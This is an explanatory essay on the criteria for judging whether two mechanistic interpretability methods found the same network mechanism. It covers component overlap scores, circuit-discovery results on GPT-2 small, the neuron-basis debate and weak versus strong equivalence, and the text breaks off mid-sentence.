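# Criteria for judging that two interpretability methods found the same mechanism

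## One network, two descriptions: what is being compared

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs are useful, but nobody decides what the intermediate numbers should mean. Researchers have invented many methods for working out what they mean, and these methods divide the network up differently. One explains the network in terms of a few dozen of its built-in parts, while another uses thousands of patterns picked out by a second trained model.

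This makes it hard to tell when two teams have found the same thing. Take indirect object identification, which is completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Researchers first traced this behaviour to a set of attention heads, which are parts of the network's architecture. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a later team studied the same behaviour using learned features and filled a gap in the earlier account. The first account is a list of heads and the second is a list of features, so it is not obvious what would make them descriptions of the same circuit.

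### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

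$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a rescaling step. Because every layer only adds, the final vector equals the token's starting vector plus the sum of all the contributions, and a researcher can ask how much any one contribution mattered.

The attention term moves information between positions. It is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to the positions it can access, then adds a weighted sum of their transformed vectors.

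The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term works on one position at a time and computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. $W_1$ turns the vector $h$ into a longer list, $\sigma$ applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry separately (ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero), and $W_2$ turns the result back into a vector of the residual stream's size. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons, though *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" more broadly, for any single entry of any activation vector. Activations are the values the network computes on a particular input, whereas the weights stay the same from input to input.

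### Explanatory bases

Individual neurons and heads often do more than one job, which makes them less useful as units of explanation. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are directions or learned units in the activations that represent something, such as a topic or a grammatical role. A direction is a weighted combination of activation entries, so measuring a feature's strength can involve many neurons.

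Whether single neurons deserve special treatment depends on the part of the network. In the hidden layer of an MLP, $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes a privileged basis, meaning that the network's own operations single them out. No operation singles out the axes of the residual stream in this way, as Barez and colleagues explain, and one could rotate them (adjusting the weights to match) without changing the computation.

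A method's explanatory basis is the set of units in which it describes a network, and each unit is a component. Neurons and attention heads are bases that come with the architecture, while other bases take work to obtain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods for obtaining them into four families. The simplest family, probes, tests whether a property chosen in advance, such as a word's part of speech, can be read from the activations. The other three families produce whole sets of components.

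Sparse autoencoders, which belong to the family of sparse dictionaries, learn to approximate an activation vector as $h \approx Dz$. The columns of $D$ are a large dictionary of feature directions, and $z$, the list of feature strengths, is almost all zeros, so each activation is approximated by a sum of a few features. A transcoder imitates a step of computation instead of reconstructing a state. It predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, again with only a few features active. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the predicted outputs of later layers. The last family splits the trained weights, rather than activations, into components.

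A learned basis brings assumptions. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a sparse autoencoder means assuming that features are directions and that few are active at a time. Even when researchers find a direction that controls some behaviour, such as refusing a request, the network may hold other representations of the same concept that they have missed.

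### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that is thought to carry out one behaviour. Formally, it is a part of the network's computational graph, in which nodes are components and arrows show where information flows. The nodes may be heads and MLP layers, or features, so the word "circuit" doesn't specify the explanatory basis.

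To check that a component matters, researchers change it and watch the output. Mueller and colleagues put this in terms of an indirect effect. Let $m$ be some measure of the output, such as how strongly the network favours "Mary" over "John", and let $z$ be an internal value that equals $z_1$ when the network runs normally on input $x$. The indirect effect of changing it to $z_2$ is

$$m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2)),$$

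where "do" means that the experimenter forces the value and lets the rest of the network run on from there. In an ablation the point is to remove what the component normally contributes, so $z_2$ is zero, or an average over many inputs, or the value from an unrelated input. In an interchange intervention the point is to transplant something specific. Suppose a component carries the name that the network is about to output. Copying its value from a sentence about Mary and Tom into a sentence about John and Sue should then change the answer in a predictable way, which is more informative than seeing the answer get worse.

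Training a sparse autoencoder establishes only that its features describe the activations well. Showing that the network uses those features requires an intervention.

### What counts as a mechanism

Philosophers of science have spent some decades studying what mechanisms are, mostly with biology in mind. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines them as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. Its standard example is the synapse, where one nerve cell releases neurotransmitter molecules that drift across a gap and bind to receptors, changing the second cell's voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing and binding are activities. The organisation includes the cells being close enough together and the steps happening in order.

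In 1996, the philosopher Stuart Glennan had defined a mechanism underlying a behaviour as a complex system that produces the behaviour through the interaction of its parts according to direct causal laws. Machamer and colleagues disliked the appeal to laws because they found few in biology. The definitions have since converged somewhat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that many now accept: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon.

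Glennan also required that a mechanism's parts have some reality outside it, so that one could in principle take a part out and study it elsewhere. A receptor molecule clearly meets this requirement and an attention head arguably does, but a direction in activation space is a harder case. The requirement may be too strict even for biology, where some parts exist only briefly. Machamer and colleagues distinguish one mechanism from another by its entities and activities, its start and finish conditions, and its functional role. For a synapse, these criteria tend to agree. But two descriptions of a neural network can match on the start and finish conditions and the role while naming different entities, and the definition does not specify which criterion should take priority.

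### The same behaviour on the same inputs

Every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, a truism known as Glennan's Law. A mechanism includes whatever is relevant to its phenomenon, so its boundaries depend on what someone is trying to explain. Two descriptions of a network can therefore describe the same mechanism only if they are meant to explain the same behaviour.

For a language model, "the same behaviour" has to include a choice of inputs. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat a model as a function from strings of text to scores for the possible next tokens, and define a task as a subset of the strings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise tie an explanation to a stated distribution of data. The choice of inputs is easy to overlook because it tends to vary with the method. Researchers who look for circuits made of heads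 usually want one circuit that reproduces a capability over a whole dataset of prompts, while those who work with transcoder features usually trace how the network reached its answer on a single prompt. If the graph for that prompt lacks a head from the circuit, the reason may just be that the head wasn't needed there.

The comparison also needs to use the same measure of the output and the same tolerance for error. A circuit that explains which of two names the network prefers may not explain the exact probability of each. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a maxim that we only ever interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and they add that the measure of precision is also a choice.

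Meeting all these conditions only makes the comparison possible. Two explanations can predict the same outputs on the same inputs while describing different intermediate steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness (the outputs match) from explanatory faithfulness (the intermediate steps match those in the model).

### Identical, equivalent or similar

Even if the two descriptions share a target, the claim that they describe the same mechanism could mean any of three things.

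The strongest claim is identity, which means that both descriptions refer to the same thing in the network. A street address and a pair of map coordinates can pick out the same house although they have nothing in common as text, and a list of heads and a list of features might be related in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002) sets out the standard account, on which everything is identical to itself and identical things share all their properties. The second principle, Leibniz's Law, implies that if the two mechanisms are identical and disabling the one found by the first method leaves the network's grammar intact, then disabling the one found by the second method must do so too.

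A weaker claim is that two things are equivalent, meaning that they match exactly in some stated respect but may be distinct. The encyclopedia's example is "is the same size as". An equivalence relation sorts things into classes, and members of a class can differ in every other way. For example, two mechanisms might be equivalent in their outputs but have no component in common.

The weakest claim is that the mechanisms are similar to some degree.

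Identity and equivalence are transitive, meaning that if $x$ stands in the relation to $y$, and $y$ to $z$, then $x$ stands in it to $z$. For identity, this follows from Leibniz's Law. If $y = z$, everything true of $y$ is true of $z$, so if $x$ is identical to $y$, it is also identical to $z$. Equivalence is transitive by definition. Similarity need not be transitive. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) borrows an example from William James in which Jamaica is like Cuba because they are neighbours, Cuba was like Russia in its politics, and Jamaica is nothing like Russia.

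Circuit matching can fail to be transitive in the same way. Suppose three methods each find four attention heads: heads 1 to 4, heads 2 to 5 and heads 3 to 6. One similarity measure that Tversky's theory allows is the number of heads two circuits share divided by the number of heads in either. By this measure, the first and second circuits score 3/5, as do the second and third, but the first and third score 2/6. If a score above one half counts as "the same circuit", the second circuit matches both of the others, but they don't match each other. This matters when recoveries form a chain. If one team matches its features to the original heads, and another team matches its transcoder features to the first team's features, we can conclude that the second team recovered the original mechanism only if the matching relation is transitive.

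Similarity can also be asymmetric. Suppose the original circuit has four heads and a later method returns twelve, including those four. The later method found all of the original circuit, but only a third of the heads it returned are in the original. The claim "we recovered the circuit" is true of the four original heads but overstates how closely the two results match.

Allowing a tolerance implicitly turns equivalence into similarity. Producing exactly the same outputs is a transitive relation, but producing outputs within one per cent of each other is not, since two small gaps can add up to a bigger one. Sun and Toneva use both notions, though they compare mechanisms in different networks. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other, which is transitive, but they measure a score between 0 and 1 based on how alike the models' internal representations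 are. They wrote six procedures for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, built transformers to carry them out, and generated 100 variants of each. Pairs of different procedures based on sorting averaged 0.43, while the sorting procedures averaged only 0.01 against the two based on counting. The graded score can therefore show that the sorting procedures are distinct yet noticeably alike, which a yes-or-no test of equivalence cannot.

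### Two hidden units

A very small network is enough to bring out the difficulty. It has two hidden units, with activations $a$ and $b$, and its output is

$$y = a + b.$$

One method reports the units themselves: $a$ and $b$ each contribute to $y$. Another method looks for directions and reports

$$s = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad d = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}},$$

together with the finding that $s$ alone drives the output, because $y = \sqrt{2}\,s$. Nothing gets lost in going from one pair to the other, since $a = (s+d)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (s-d)/\sqrt{2}$. Both reports are correct.

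They come apart when someone starts deleting things. Take an input on which $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, and set one quantity at a time to zero while holding its partner in the same pair fixed:

| Deleted | $a$ | $b$ | $s$ | $d$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4 |
| $a$ | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |
| $b$ | 3 | 0 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 3 |
| $s$ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| $d$ | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0 | 4 |

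Deleting a single variable in one description is never equivalent to deleting a single variable in the other. Deleting $a$ changes both $s$ and $d$. Deleting $s$ turns $(3, 1)$ into $(1, -1)$, which brings the output to zero but removes neither unit. Deleting $d$ changes both units and leaves the output unchanged.

The choice of axes can also make neurons look confusing. If $s$ tracks one concept and $d$ another, then $a$ and $b$ each respond to both, and a researcher who examined only the units would call them polysemantic. Yet the $s$ and $d$ directions are at right angles and don't interfere with each other, a possibility that Shi and colleagues stress. The choice of inputs also matters. On inputs where $a$ always equals $b$, $d$ is always zero and $y = 2a$, so "$a$ alone drives the output" predicts $y$ as well as either report does.

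The simplicity of $y = a + b$ is useful because every quantity is known, so any disagreement has to come from the standard of sameness. One could fairly object that this is hardly a mechanism, because philosophers distinguish organised systems from aggregates like this one, whose properties are sums of the properties of their parts.

There are four criteria for judging whether two descriptions pick out the same mechanism. The component criterion is met if they name the same parts of the network. The functional-role criterion is met if the mechanisms, or their parts, turn the same inputs into the same outputs. The causal-graph criterion is met if the descriptions' causal graphs match once finer details are merged, an idea that the theory of causal abstraction makes exact. The intervention criterion is met if corresponding changes made inside the network have the effects that both descriptions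 predict. The criteria can give different answers about whether $a$ and $b$ are the same mechanism as $s$.

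## Same components

The component criterion, the most literal of the four, is whether two descriptions name the same parts of the network. Researchers can apply it without knowing what the parts do, so it is easy to automate. Those who build tools for finding circuits often test them this way. They run the tool on a behaviour that someone has already explained and check whether it finds the same parts.

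Two lists rarely match exactly, so the result is usually a score.

### Scoring an overlap

A common score for two sets of components $A$ and $B$ is the ratio applied earlier to the three overlapping circuits, which is known as the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If researchers already trust $A$ as a reference circuit, the one-sided scores recall and precision are more informative. Recall is the share of $A$ that $B$ contains, and precision is the share of $B$ that belongs to $A$. The method described earlier returned twelve heads, including all four in the original circuit, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 1/3.

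These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in much of this research, has 144 attention heads. If two sets of 26 heads are drawn at random, each head in the first set has a 26/144 chance of being in the second. On average the sets share $26 \times 26/144 \approx 4.7$ heads, which gives a Jaccard index of about $4.7/(52-4.7) \approx 0.10$. The standard deviation is about 1.8 heads, so ten shared heads would be unlikely to occur by chance, even though the index would be only 0.24. Larger circuits overlap more by chance. If each set holds a fraction $p$ of all components, the chance index is roughly $p/(2-p)$, which reaches one third when each circuit contains half the components.

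Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is defined as $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the fraction of components on which the two lists agree (both include or both exclude) and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two methods each select 26 of a model's 144 heads, and 13 heads are on both lists. Both methods also exclude 105 heads, so $p_o = 118/144 = 0.82$. Since $p_e = 0.70$, $\kappa$ is only 0.39. One could also report the same result as 82% agreement, as precision and recall of 50%, or as a Jaccard index of 0.33.

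When both methods score every component instead of returning a list, researchers can also compare the rankings. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two methods put the components in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. It needs no cutoff, but it weights the order of thousands of irrelevant components as heavily as the order of the few that matter.

A threshold on overlap is not transitive, as those three circuits showed, but there is a limit to how much a chain can lose, because $1 - J$ behaves like a distance:

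$$J(A,C) \ge J(A,B) + J(B,C) - 1.$$

If component sets A and B have a Jaccard similarity of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C have a similarity of at least 0.8. If both similarities are only 0.5, A and C may have no components in common, as when A = {1}, B = {1,2} and C = {2}.

### The indirect-object circuit and its recoveries

Researchers have tried to rediscover the circuit for indirect object identification more often than any other. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced it by hand in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They used causal interventions such as path patching, which replaces the value travelling along one route through the network with its value on a different prompt. Their explanation has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Name-mover heads copy the right name to the output, S-inhibition heads suppress the repeated name (the subject, or S), and negative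 name movers push against the right answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledged gaps in their explanation.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, one of the first algorithms for finding circuits automatically. It starts at the output and works backwards through the connections, or edges. At each edge it substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt, one that lacks the behaviour, and permanently deletes the edge if the model's predictions change by less than a threshold $\tau$. Every head in the indirect-object circuit shown in the paper was in the 2022 list, so that run had perfect precision for heads. Recall was worse, since ACDC never recovered the negative heads when it judged edges by the gap between the scores of the two names, and recovered them only at very small $\tau$ when it judged edges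 by the whole output distribution.

To avoid depending on one threshold, Conmy and colleagues varied $\tau$ and plotted the share of reference edges found against the share of other edges wrongly included. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing. ACDC had a larger area on the indirect-object task than the two older methods they adapted for comparison. Its cleanest result was on another task, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, where it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. Conmy and colleagues warn that human-made references, such as the 1,041-edge one for the indirect-object task, probably include superfluous edges and omit important ones, so an apparent error by the algorithm may be an error in the reference.

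Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a faster method. Testing every edge separately takes a huge number of runs, so EAP estimates the effect of corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ as

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the normal and corrupted prompts and $\nabla_v L$ measures how sensitive the loss $L$ is to the input of $v$. One backward pass supplies the sensitivities for all edges at once. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared EAP with ACDC against hand-found circuits for three tasks, including this one. EAP had the largest area under the curve on two of the three.

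A good match with the reference does not guarantee a good circuit. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) corrupted every edge outside a circuit and measured how much of the model's performance survived. EAP's circuits shared many nodes with the hand-found ones, but on the indirect-object task they levelled off at about 60% of the model's preference for the right name, whereas circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 80%. On a verb-agreement task, EAP's circuits preserved none of the model's performance until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP undervalued a single edge, from the input to the first MLP, which an overlap score counts the same as any other.

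Hanna and colleagues also proposed EAP-IG, a variant that averages the gradient over several blends of the normal and corrupted inputs. Their results show why rank correlation can mislead. Over all edges, plain EAP's ranking was closer to that of exact patching, yet EAP-IG often found more faithful circuits. EAP-IG's ranking was closer only among the top 50 or so edges, which were the ones that mattered.

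The reference circuit is now so well known that if an AI agent investigates GPT-2 small and returns the 2022 list, even a perfect overlap could come from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes name movers, S-inhibition heads and particular induction heads as the "canonical heads reported" for that network.

### How well a method agrees with itself

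A second method should not have to match the first more closely than the first matches itself when rerun on comparable data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this self-agreement for EAP and its variants on three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B) and three tasks, including indirect object identification. They drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement, found a circuit from each, and compared the circuits' edges in pairs. The mean Jaccard index was 0.56. It was 0.79 for freshly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, though the paraphrase test excluded the verb-agreement task. Results were steadier on GPT-2 small than on the Llama models, but even on GPT-2 small the scores sometimes fell into separate clusters, as if the procedure were switching between a few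 distinct circuits.

Some of this variation comes from the network itself. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on each indirect-object prompt, and found that an edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. The EAP approximation added noise, which often raised the standard deviation above the mean.

Their most striking figures come from changing the method's settings on one of the Llama models. On the indirect-object task, one variant's circuit had an overlap of 0.071 with the median circuit. The two circuits had nine and six edges, and shared one out of 14 distinct edges. But both disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the difference between them is little evidence about the mechanism. The result for the year-completion task is more worrying. Circuits of 10 and 28 edges each disagreed with the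 model on only about a fifth of prompts, yet they shared just three edges, an overlap of 0.086. The difference in size explains part of this, but the overlap would have been 0.36 if the large circuit had contained all of the small one.

Whether instability counts against a claim of sameness depends on its source. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (ICML 2026) separates three kinds of variance. Resampling variance appears when new prompts are drawn from the same distribution, and the paper's improved method, CEAP, substantially reduces it. Rephrasing variance appears because prompts built on different templates tend to activate different circuits. The third kind, in which a circuit that is faithful on average does badly on individual prompts, is mostly harmless and often stems from how the score is defined. On this account, better statistics can fix the first kind but not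 the second, and two teams that use different templates may both be right about different circuits. Circuits stayed fairly stable under the paraphrases that Méloux and colleagues used, so the size of the rephrasing effect presumably depends on how much the wording changes.

How much the circuits for individual examples overlap depends heavily on the units used to describe them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks in five models, keeping the top 10% of units each time. They defined a task's circuit as the units that appear in at least half of its examples' circuits. The task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit when the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were single neurons.

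They also compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. On the same task, the two methods' circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks scored 0.56. The components reported therefore depended more on the method than on the task. This is largely because certain MLP blocks appear whatever the task. In the Gemma 2 models, they made up more than 90% of EAP-IG's circuits.

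A random set of components is too easy a baseline. The circuit that the same method returns for an unrelated task is a harder and fairer one. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found a node overlap of at least 0.25 between every pair of tasks they tried, well above what random sets of that size would usually give. Edge overlaps were often between 0.05 and 0.15, so comparing edges is a more demanding test than comparing nodes.

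Two methods can also agree well above chance despite a low score. Li and Subramani's two methods scored 0.16 for neurons and 0.23 for components, but the neuron-level agreement is much stronger relative to chance. So few neurons recur that a typical task circuit must contain under 1% of all neurons, and random sets of that size would score below 0.01. Random component circuits would score about 0.05 if each held a tenth of the network.

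### When the lists are in different units

Everything so far compares heads with heads or edges with edges. If one list contains heads and the other contains sparse autoencoder features, the Jaccard index is zero regardless of what the network does, because the lists cannot share any members.

The sparse-autoencoder work on indirect object identification is in this position. The 2024 study that filled a gap in the circuit gave its description in terms of features. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also uses sparse features, to study where GPT-2 small goes wrong on the task; the model completed 79.7% of the prompts correctly. The task was chosen partly because the published circuit offers something to compare with. Checking for shared components, though, requires translating the features and the circuit's components into common units.

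The coarsest basis for comparing components is location, meaning the layer and token position. By this criterion, a feature active at the last token in layer 9 matches a head that writes to that token in the same layer. This is easy to check but lenient, because all twelve heads in that layer match equally well.

Subspaces allow a finer comparison. Each head in GPT-2 small writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, but its output lies in a subspace of at most 64. A researcher can project a feature's direction onto that subspace and measure the fraction of its squared length that remains. A random direction would keep $64/768$ on average, or about 8%, so a feature that keeps 90% clearly belongs with that head. The test becomes uninformative if the researcher combines too many heads, because twelve subspaces of 64 dimensions can span all 768, and every feature then lies within them.

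The third option is to compare weights. A neuron has its own row of $W_1$ and column of $W_2$, and a head has its own matrices, so one can check whether two components use the same weights. This suits methods that split the network's weights into pieces, but not sparse autoencoders or transcoders, because their features have their own weights, which are not part of the network.

In the two-unit network, where $y = a + b$, the component criterion gives different verdicts for different substrates, so it can't be applied until one is chosen. One report lists $a$ and $b$, and the other lists $s$. The reports have nothing in common when compared by name, but they are identical when compared by location. When they are compared as subspaces, $s$ lies wholly inside the plane that $a$ and $b$ span but covers only one of its two dimensions, so the overlap is complete as a fraction of $s$ and half as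 a fraction of the plane.

Even two bases of the same kind can be hard to match. Many sparse autoencoders keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features at each position and set the rest to zero. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained such autoencoders on the same network from different random starting points and transferred attribution graphs between them. Much of a graph was lost when each autoencoder kept only its own selected features, and the lost part lay on features just below the cutoff. With $k = 32$, a feature that ranks 33rd counts as absent. Some apparent disagreements about components therefore arise because a feature scores just above the cutoff in one autoencoder and just below it in the other.

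### Whether neurons are the right units

The choice would be less arbitrary if the network had a preferred set of units. MLP layers do in one sense, since their neurons form a privileged basis. If $a$ and $b$ are the outputs of such neurons, one could argue that they are the real parts and $s$ is a summary of both. Whether neurons are also *meaningful* units has been an open question, and for several years most researchers thought they were not. The AI company Anthropic (2022) reported that clean matches between neurons and features seemed rare in large language models. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, which was a main reason for training sparse autoencoders.

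In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce some of the early evidence for tangled neurons. A neuron has two poles, its positive activations and its negative activations. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

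Two papers in November supported parts of the case. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a model that routes each token to a few specialised blocks, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model is active on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about who wrote one of the Gospels and one about a program that cracks passwords. The program is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds "John" both times. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That is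 a weaker claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another.

The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied with measurements on 23 models. They allowed each model's loss to rise by at most 2.9% and counted how many neurons it had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This suggests that a complete explanation in neurons could be very long. It doesn't refute the claim that each neuron has one job, which inneratom-ai had yet to test.

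If Cammarata is right, the component criterion is much easier to use for MLP layers. Researchers could translate every feature into the neurons that produce it and compare the results. A mismatch would then mean that the two methods had found different parts. But if neurons are just one basis among many, a mismatch in neurons may only reflect the translation. If the neuron side wins this debate, I expect that to settle less than it seems to.

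The dispute does not concern attention heads, which make up the indirect-object circuit. Given Li and Subramani's figure of 3.9%, even perfectly interpretable neurons recur so rarely across examples that a strict comparison of neurons would yield different mechanisms for "John and Mary" and "Tom and Sue".

### Too strict and too lax

One objection to the criterion is that it fails when components are redundant. Suppose two heads both copy the right name, and the network needs only one of them. ACDC would delete the connection of whichever head it tested first, because the other head still copies the name, and would then keep the other head. A second run that tested them in the opposite order would keep the opposite head. The two results would not overlap, although both runs found the same job done in the same way. Such cases need not be unusual, since entirely separate groups of neurons can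 have the same effect on the output.

Researchers could try to fix the component criterion by treating interchangeable parts as one. They could report every head that appears in some good circuit, or group the heads that can stand in for each other. But to decide that two heads are interchangeable, they have to look at what the heads do, which the criterion was supposed to make unnecessary.

The opposite objection is that the criterion is too lenient. Two researchers could list the same S-inhibition heads but disagree about how those heads work. One might hold that the heads lower the score of "John" directly, the other that they turn the name movers' attention away from "John". The two lists have a Jaccard index of 1, but the accounts predict different results if someone freezes the name movers' attention and then removes the S-inhibition heads. The problem is more serious when rival algorithms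 fit the same weights.

Published circuits show the same weakness across tasks. Li and Subramani found that, when the units were heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered performance on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category, which had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit recovered 61% of the capitals circuit's performance on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% of the category circuit's performance on the category task. The circuits for two variants of the year-completion task had a similar overlap, 0.64, but each worked well on the other's prompts.

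## Same functional role

Two circuits can share most of their components but do different jobs, as with the circuits for capitals and for word categories. The functional-role criterion compares what the components in each description do, regardless of which components they are. Researchers can apply it to the whole mechanism or to its parts.

Let $f_1(x)$ and $f_2(x)$ be the outputs that two descriptions of the whole mechanism predict for input $x$. The descriptions match if $f_1(x) = f_2(x)$ for every $x$ in the agreed set of inputs.

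The role of a part has two halves: which inputs activate it, and what it does to the output when it is active. A language model's output is a list of scores (logits), one for each possible next token. Suppose component $c$ has activation $a_c(x)$ on input $x$, and each unit of activation adds $w_c(t)$ to the logit of token $t$. Its direct contribution is then

$$R_c(x,t) = a_c(x)\,w_c(t).$$

Two descriptions match part by part if their components can be paired so that both components in each pair have the same $R_c$. A looser version pairs groups of components, since several neurons together might do what one feature does. $R_c$ leaves out effects that reach the output through later components, so a full account of a component's role has to include them.

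### Weak and strong equivalence

Comparing whole mechanisms by their outputs doesn't show how they produce those outputs. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn addressed this gap in 1984 by distinguishing weak from strong equivalence. Buller defines both terms exactly in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*. Two procedures are weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if, in addition, every intermediate state $S$ of one has exactly one counterpart $f(S)$ in the other, and whenever the first procedure goes from $S_1$ to $S_2$, the second goes from $f(S_1)$ to $f(S_2)$.

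Buller discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. It might be computing

$$(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5) + n,$$

or it might compute the same product and then add $2n - n$. On input 6, both procedures add 6 to 120, but only the second forms the number 12 along the way. No test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart. Flanagan was willing to accept both as explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller objects that they are incompatible hypotheses about what the computer does between input and output, so at most one is true.

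The difference matters when someone asks about more than the answer. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn asks why a calculator is especially fast at finding the logarithm of 1. Explaining that requires knowing the calculator's method, including whether it has some answers already stored. A calculator that looks up a logarithm and one that computes it can be weakly equivalent.

In the two-unit network, where $y = a + b$, both reports predict the same $y$ on every input, so the whole mechanisms match, but their parts do not. Increasing $a$ or $b$ by 1 adds 1 to the output, while increasing $s$ by 1 adds $\sqrt{2}$ and increasing $d$ adds nothing, so neither $s$ nor $d$ has the same role as $a$ or $b$. The two reports are still strongly equivalent by Buller's definition, because $(a,b)$ and $(s,d)$ determine each other, so every hidden state in one report has exactly one counterpart in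 the other, and both lead to the same $y$. Strong equivalence compares whole states, whereas the part-by-part test also depends on how each report divides a state into parts.

### Matching outputs by a different computation

Transcoders make the gap between weak and strong equivalence a practical problem, because researchers train them to match a layer's outputs, not the steps that produce them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution graphs based on cross-layer transcoders in the Anthropic paper *Circuit Tracing*. They warn that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might use a different mechanism from the original network. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely a replacement's responses to perturbations match the original network's. For each prompt they study, they also add the transcoder's errors back in so that the outputs match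 exactly. Because this correction guarantees the match, it is no evidence that the mechanisms are the same.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a case in which the right answer is known. The original layer takes the absolute value of each entry of its input, using two ReLU neurons per entry:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Most entries of a typical input are zero, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs recovers almost exactly these neurons.

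Olah then made one input, $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, recur in the training data. At a repetition rate of 5%, the transcoder acquired an extra feature that contributes

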